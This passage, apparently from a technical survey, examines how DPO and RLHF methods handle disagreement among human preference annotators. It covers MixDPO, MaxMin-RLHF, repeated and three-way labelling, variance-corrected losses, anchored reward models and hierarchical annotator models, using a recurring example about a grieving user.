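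The method also draws a new sensitivity for every comparison, regardless of who made it. It therefore ignores the repeated choices that let economists separate lasting differences between people from noise, and amounts to DPO with a differently shaped curve. Because the sensitivity s is always positive, MixDPO can describe annotators who rank the replies the same way, but not annotators who want opposite replies. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For the grieving user, MixDPO still fits a single reward difference to a 61% vote.

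*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) instead lets the noise vary by prompt and adds the annotators' own statements of how strongly they preferred a response. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best version of the method won 68% and 65% of comparisons with DPO on two sets of prompts from HelpSteer3. That version also corrects for response length, so the gain can't be attributed to the stated strengths alone. Another reward model judged the comparisons, so it is unclear whether a divided public would agree with the results.

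### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to protect minorities, trains the policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. It first uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm to sort annotators into groups, each with its own reward model. Policy training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy for that group. *MPO* (2025) explains that this objective is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards under the least favourable weights.

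In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive text and 20% for short text. Training with a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of annotators. The win rates below are against Tulu2-7B before this training.

| Training (majority : minority) | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
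|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 58% | 60% |

At a 10:1 ratio, the single reward model misordered most of the minority's pairs. These accuracy figures are stronger evidence than the win rates, which are based on 50 prompts and are each uncertain by about 7 points. Chakraborty and colleagues describe evenly split groups for their own method, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, where the minority gains 8 points. The simulated groups also differed so clearly that the algorithm assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds, which may not happen with real annotators.

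Shirali and colleagues object to the max-min target itself, because comparisons don't reveal which group is worst off, so the outcome can depend on a number that no annotator supplied. Suppose one group values A at 2 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy gives A a third of the time, so each group gets an expected value of 2/3. Adding 5 to both of the first group's values changes none of its choices, but the second group is then always worse off, so the policy gives B every time.

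Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the reference policy. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, any change hurts one of the two groups, so the max-min policy is the reference policy itself. This approach protects both groups from loss, but it makes the reference policy the standard of fairness.

### Is caution on contested pairs desirable?

Standard pooling has a similar but milder tendency. When it shrinks the reward difference on a contested pair, the policy stays closer to the reference. Halpern and colleagues describe how pooled rewards are higher for compromise responses that no group strongly dislikes and lower for polarising ones. A developer serving millions of people may want this, particularly on religion or politics, where the wrong reply can offend.

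Critics usually object that such a rule favors bland answers. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse tastes, and the third values only the medium summary, at 1. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average, and medium ones 1. Yet a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons with either of the others, so pooling ranks it first. They also found a case in a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric vehicle, where the top answer in the pooled ranking was only the second or third choice of each political group.

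How much the distortion lowers the average value of the summaries depends on the penalty weight λ. Suppose the reference policy writes each length a third of the time. With λ at 0.5, the pooled policy stays close to the reference, and its summaries are worth 1.22 on average, compared with 1.27 for the best policy under the same penalty. With λ at an extreme 0.005, the pooled policy writes medium summaries 86% of the time, and the average falls to 1.05, below that of the reference policy. The pooled policy stays near the reference at the higher λ because the pooled rewards differ only slightly, and lowering λ turns that small difference into a strong preference for the compromise of medium summaries.

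Giving the grieving user the religious reply 88% of the time instead of 71% would raise expected reward by 0.51 for the half that wants it and lower it by 0.17 for the other half. People who think losses should count for more than gains can reasonably reject this change. Uncertainty about the numbers is a weaker reason to reject it. The training objective rises in proportion to the reward, so a developer who is unsure of the average difference does best by using its expected value. If tastes are symmetric, that value is further from zero than the pooled log-odds.

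Staying close to the reference policy isn't neutral either, because it favors people whose views that policy already reflects. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that current models seldom offer replies with traditional values. If the reference policy gives the religious reply only 5% of the time, training on the average difference would raise that to 28%, while training on the pooled log-odds would raise it to only 11%.

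Pooling shrinks reward differences according to how much annotators disagree, whether the subject is grief or the length of a summary, and it can inflate them on lopsided pairs. The argument for caution therefore supports a deliberate rule that developers can state and defend, such as extra weight on losses.

Much of the conflict also comes from giving everybody the same policy. With λ at 0.5, a policy that took into account which half a grieving user belonged to would give the religious reply 99.8% of the time to one half and 12% to the other. Its average reward, measured relative to the secular reply, would be 1.44, compared with 0.88 for the best single policy. Brodkey and colleagues train a policy of this kind for groups that may overlap. In their coffee experiment, it lowered the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method requires data on each person's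 groups both during training and when the policy replies.

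## What data and models can recover the lost preference strength

To recover the population-average difference without the sign estimator's assumption that tastes are symmetric, a developer needs different data. When each person casts only one anonymous vote, lasting disagreement, momentary wavering and ties that annotators had to break all look the same in the data.

The 61% vote in the grieving-user example could come from its two camps or from identical annotators with a difference of 0.45. It could also come from annotators who pick at random 78% of the time, because they see no difference between the replies, and choose the religious reply the rest of the time.

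### Asking twice and allowing ties

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota work out which extra questions distinguish these populations. They count a vote for A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and a tie as 0, and define stable disagreement as the variance, across annotators, of each person's average answer. A 61% vote is compatible with any stable disagreement from 0 to 0.95.

Asking the same annotator the same question twice identifies this quantity, which is twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with themselves. Ties must be handled separately, by letting annotators abstain and counting how many do.

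| Population | Religious share of votes | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, 3 and −1 | 61% | 47.5% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Identical annotators, 0.45 | 61% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Identical annotators who usually see a tie | 61% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 78% |

In the two-camp population the gap is about 23 percentage points, so the stable disagreement is about 0.47. The other two populations have no gap and can be told apart only if annotators have the option to abstain.

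The distinction affects what a developer should do next. Averaging more votes helps with momentary noise, personalising the model helps with stable disagreement, and a question that mostly produces ties may need a clearer prompt. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions of all three kinds with matching vote shares. A rule that used only anonymous votes chose the right remedy at a rate close to chance. Repeats alone could not pick out the tie-heavy questions, and abstentions alone could not separate noise from stable disagreement. With both, the rule identified all three kinds. But the simulated data followed the theory exactly, and each question had 512 anonymous votes, whereas most pairs in a preference dataset have one.

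The method also assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their stable views. Someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a random choice look like a stable preference. Two annotators with the same values can also disagree consistently if one always reads "helpful" as "short" and the other reads it as "thorough".

Even perfect repeats don't determine the average strength of preference. They fix the mean and variance of annotators' choice probabilities, but many sets of reward differences share both. If tastes are normally distributed, a 61% vote and a 24.2% self-disagreement rate imply an average difference of about 0.9, close to the 1 that two equal camps imply. The vote share and both disagreement rates would be the same if 76% of annotators preferred the religious reply by about 1.4 and 24% preferred the secular one by about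 6, but the average would be about −0.4. Repeats therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty if the population is symmetric, but they can't rule out a small minority with very strong preferences.

### Choosing among three responses

Another remedy is to change the question so that a single answer from each person carries more information. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider a population in which half the annotators have some set of weights on the features of responses and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Votes on every pair then split evenly whether the weights are tiny or enormous, and showing annotators more pairs doesn't help if each person votes only once.

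Choices among three replies can distinguish annotators with opposing tastes from indifferent ones. Suppose the replies score 1, 0 and −1 for religious tone, and half the annotators weight tone by 2 while the other half weight it by −2. An annotator in the first half picks the three replies 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and an annotator in the second half has the reverse pattern. Together they choose each extreme reply 44% of the time and the middle one 12% of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each reply a third of the time. With weights of 1 and −1, the middle reply's share would be 24%, so its share also indicates how strong the opposing tastes are.

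Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. If each person chooses once among at least three options, and there are unlimited people, the whole distribution of tastes can be recovered. Its mean gives the population-average difference for any pair. The conditions are that

- rewards are weighted sums of known features, with the usual Gumbel noise,
- the features vary freely around zero,
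- people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see, and
- the taste distribution doesn't have very heavy tails.

Normal distributions satisfy the last condition but lognormal ones don't, and lognormal weights fitted the Danish travellers best. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the kind of population whose mean was hardest to estimate.

A method that could identify people's tastes with data from unlimited people may also fail with a realistic sample. In McFadden and Train's simulation of single choices among three options, a test nearly always failed to detect that people had opposed tastes.

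An experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, choosing phrases from a personality questionnaire. Each simulated person answered once. The researchers then used the expectation-maximisation algorithm to divide people into types and train a policy for each type with DPO. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked its preferences correctly.

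| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everybody | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Types learned from two-way choices | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Types learned from three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| True types known, with more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities from near chance to 58%, still far below what the true labels allow.

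Collecting several choices from each person is another way to recover preference strength. In the two-camp population, an annotator who picks the religious reply once has a 78% chance of belonging to the camp that favours it. After two such picks the chance is 93%, and after four it is 99%. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairwise comparisons identify a person's weights without any three-way choices, but the number needed grows with the number of features, and a reward model may have thousands.

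### Correcting the loss with linked labels

A developer may not need to know every annotator's weights. The expansion of the logistic function in the section on averaging needs only the variance, across annotators, of the reward difference between the two responses being compared. Shirali and colleagues show how to estimate this variance from pairs of labels. The data need to show only that the same person gave both labels in a pair. Those labels can concern different prompts, so nobody has to answer a question twice.

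The method first trains a model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two given choices. The developer then gives this model the same pair twice, which yields the variance of annotators' choice probabilities on that pair. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average difference converts this to an approximate variance of the reward differences:

variance of differences ≈ variance of choice probabilities / σ′(d)²

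The corrected DPO loss adds the expansion's variance term to its predicted probability, so a policy can match a 61% vote with a larger reward difference.

This correction works best when annotators disagree only mildly, which is also when pooling distorts the preference least. With equal camps at 1.5 and 0.5, the pooled log-odds are 0.94, and the correction restores the average of 1.00. On the grieving-user pair, one round of correction raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.83. But the variance formula depends on the average difference, so the developer has to recalculate the variance, and the estimate then climbs to 0.99, 1.11 and beyond, because no value satisfies both formulas on this pair.

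Shirali and colleagues tested a corrected version of DPO on an artificial problem with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured the compromise responses, whereas the policy with the highest average reward favoured responses on either side of them. Corrected DPO also favoured responses on either side, and it moved closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory prescribes.

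They also found a loss that recovers the average exactly. It requires one label from every type of user on each pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. In the grieving-user population, two people, one from each camp, would both choose the religious reply 25.6% of the time and both choose the secular one 3.5% of the time. The log-odds of the religious reply when they agree are 2, and dividing by the number of types gives 1, the population-average difference.

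The Bradley–Terry odds of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms add. Recovering the preference strength this way requires one person of each type. Two people drawn at random both choose the religious reply 37.3% of the time and the secular one 15.2% of the time. Half the log-odds of those two outcomes is 0.45, the same as the pooled estimate, so a developer who doesn't know which annotators belong to which type gets no improvement over pooling.

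The method also discards 71% of the grieving-user labels, and this share grows quickly with the number of types. If ten types were all indifferent between two responses, only 0.2% of the panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this general form that converges on the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. They describe this as a conflict between consistency (getting the right answer with enough data) and sample efficiency (using all the available data).

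Their larger experiment hides this problem. They relabelled Anthropic's HH data with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. The unanimous-label loss raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But to build the dataset, the researchers drew fresh labels from the three types until the labels agreed, so every pair got a usable label. With real people, the most contested pairs would need many rounds of labelling, and annotators with firm views would never agree.

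Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model to each annotator type, averaging the rewards and relabeling the dataset with the average, instead of training the policy directly on the votes. A developer can then run any standard method on the relabeled data. This uses all the labels and recovers the average reward, provided that each type's rewards can be learned, but it requires more training and storage.

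### Two anchors for the scale

Comparisons alone can't set the scale of a model that gives each response a mean reward and a spread. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding absolute judgements. For each response, they ask whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, in effect grading it as poor, acceptable or good.

If the thresholds are at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. A response that exceeds them 69% and 50% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2. One threshold would give only the mean's distance from it divided by the spread. Two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns, with the distance between the thresholds as the unit of measurement.

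This unit is better than choice noise because it doesn't change when annotators become more careless. But absolute judgements, unlike comparisons, are affected by how lenient each annotator is. A generous annotator places more responses above both thresholds, and the model treats the difference between generous and strict annotators as spread. Fang and colleagues also prove that the error depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so even a huge number of comparisons can't make up for too few anchor labels.

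They trained the model on four datasets in which several people or models had judged each pair. The table gives accuracy for two of them, with Llama-3.2-3B as the starting model. RewardBench is a widely used test of reward models, and PPE-P is based on human votes.

| Training data and test | Bradley–Terry, trained on vote shares | Mean and spread, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
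|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% | 61.4% |

The gains are large on RewardBench but small on human votes, where the anchors made the models trained on MultiPref less accurate than the plain Bradley–Terry model.

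Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small policy, Llama-3.2-1B, and scored the results on 500 prompts with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B. The anchored versions did best in both best-of-n selection and training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The three models without anchors performed similarly in best-of-n. In PPO, policies trained with the unanchored mean-and-spread model or a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority votes soon got worse, because they learned to exploit errors in the rewards. Best-of-n selection also improved when the researchers subtracted a multiple of the spread from the mean, which penalises responses whose rewards are uncertain.

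The researchers created the anchor labels without human input, by taking scores from another reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, and cutting them at two quantiles. The baselines didn't get these labels, so much of the gain may come from copying a stronger model. A single score per response also doesn't show how much people differ about it, so any spread the model learns from these anchors reflects how predictable the other model's score is. The mathematics shows that two thresholds would be enough if people supplied the labels, but the experiments don't test that case.

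### Putting the annotator into the model

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can restore the annotator index. A hierarchical reward model, also called a random-effects model, is the mixed logit applied to responses. It has a shared reward function and an individual deviation from it for each annotator. Like PEBS, it pulls each person's estimate toward the average.

How far the model pulls a person's estimate toward the average depends on which comparisons the person made. In the earlier example, annotators' weights on religious tone have a standard deviation of 1.5. One comparison between replies that differ by one point in tone lets the model keep at most 36% of a person's departure from the average. Five such comparisons let it keep up to 74%, and twenty up to 92%. Comparisons that don't involve tone add nothing. Estimating the population average is easier than estimating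 any one person's weights, because a few linked choices from each of thousands of people can reveal the spread even when no individual's tastes are clear.

One annotator's comparisons can also help estimate another's preferences if their tastes combine a few underlying dimensions. *Preference Completion* (2015) analyses this for many users who compare items from a fixed list. With 10,000 users, 10,000 items and five dimensions, each user has to make on the order of 10 comparisons, against 50,000 if each user is modelled alone (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors). This number rises with the ratio of items to users, however, and in preference data nearly every response is a new item. The saving therefore carries over only if a small set of learned features can represent the items.

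Liu, Lu and Sun instead use what the developer knows about each annotator, such as age or education. Their model multiplies a reward function that everyone shares by a sensitivity that depends on these characteristics. One label per person is enough because the characteristics replace the index. As with MixDPO, the choices don't determine the scale of the rewards, so the researchers set it by fixing part of the sensitivity function in advance. The procedure alternates between updating the rewards and the sensitivities. It also produces confidence intervals, which a developer can use to pick the response whose reward has the highest lower bound.

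The weak point is the rater characteristics, since demographic labels revealed little about PRISM's raters in Raj's tests. The dispute among choice modellers over taste and scale also applies here, because differences in taste may appear as differences in sensitivity if the model doesn't allow for them. Khorasani and colleagues similarly caution against interpreting their own fitted scales as a measure of annotation noise, and they show that variation in response length alone can affect such a scale.

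A third approach, often called in-context adaptation, keeps the reward model's parameters fixed and includes some of a person's earlier choices in the input with the new pair. This suits personalisation because a new user can supply a few examples and the model needs no retraining. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* uses this approach.

| Approach | Data needed | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
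|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical annotator effects | Several choices per identified annotator, on pairs that vary the same features | A shape for the taste distribution; tastes unrelated to which pairs a person sees | The average difference, its spread and an estimate for each annotator |
| Sensitivity that depends on context | Characteristics of the annotator with each label | One shared reward function; part of the sensitivity known in advance | The shared reward difference, on the scale set by the known part |
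| In-context adaptation | Linked choices from many people in training, and a few from each new user | New users resemble the training population; their examples bear on the new pair | Predictions for one person |

Only the hierarchical model is designed to estimate the population-average reward difference when tastes vary. In-context adaptation could also estimate it if the developer ran the model on examples from many representative people and averaged the reward differences. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead would give the pooled log-odds again.

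### Are annotators consistent enough to model?

All three approaches assume that a person has stable preferences to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators lack them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

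PRISM reports 683 cases in which one annotator rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. It also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few people supplied most of the consistent cases.

They then looked at 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have weighed real but conflicting considerations differently each time. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model was scored 87 once and 54 another time.

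In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the rating pairs were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

These findings are a serious warning, but they concern ratings, and the models above use comparisons. A rater's generous mood or lenient temperament cancels out when responses are compared. PRISM's participants also usually saw several responses side by side, so a greeting may have scored 10 next to better greetings and 100 next to worse ones. The worst inconsistencies involved content that nobody has strong views about, so they cast less doubt on a model of how people differ on religion than they would if most of the 44 cases had been about religion.

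Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a richer model to absorb the noise, because adding annotator parameters treats two different problems as points on a single scale. They say a response with no preference behind it should be dropped, while one that depends on wording calls for a better question. They are partly right. A person's sensitivity multiplier would approach zero if they chose at random on everything, but a single number can't describe someone who answers carelessly about greetings but has firm preferences about faith.

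Ghafouri and colleagues also find that the more consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and that removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A hierarchical model that treats noise and taste as independent would miss this connection, so it should let the two be correlated. The direction of cause is unclear, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the same pattern would appear even if all annotators were equally careful. Filtering on consistency could then remove people for giving moderate ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, and they found no demographic or psychological trait that predicts who will be inconsistent.

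Testing every annotator fully would be expensive, but they point out that a small set of repeated items can be informative. If 100 annotators compared the two replies in the grieving-user pair twice, some weeks apart, the self-disagreement rate would have a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the 24% expected with two camps from the 47.5% expected in a population with no lasting differences.
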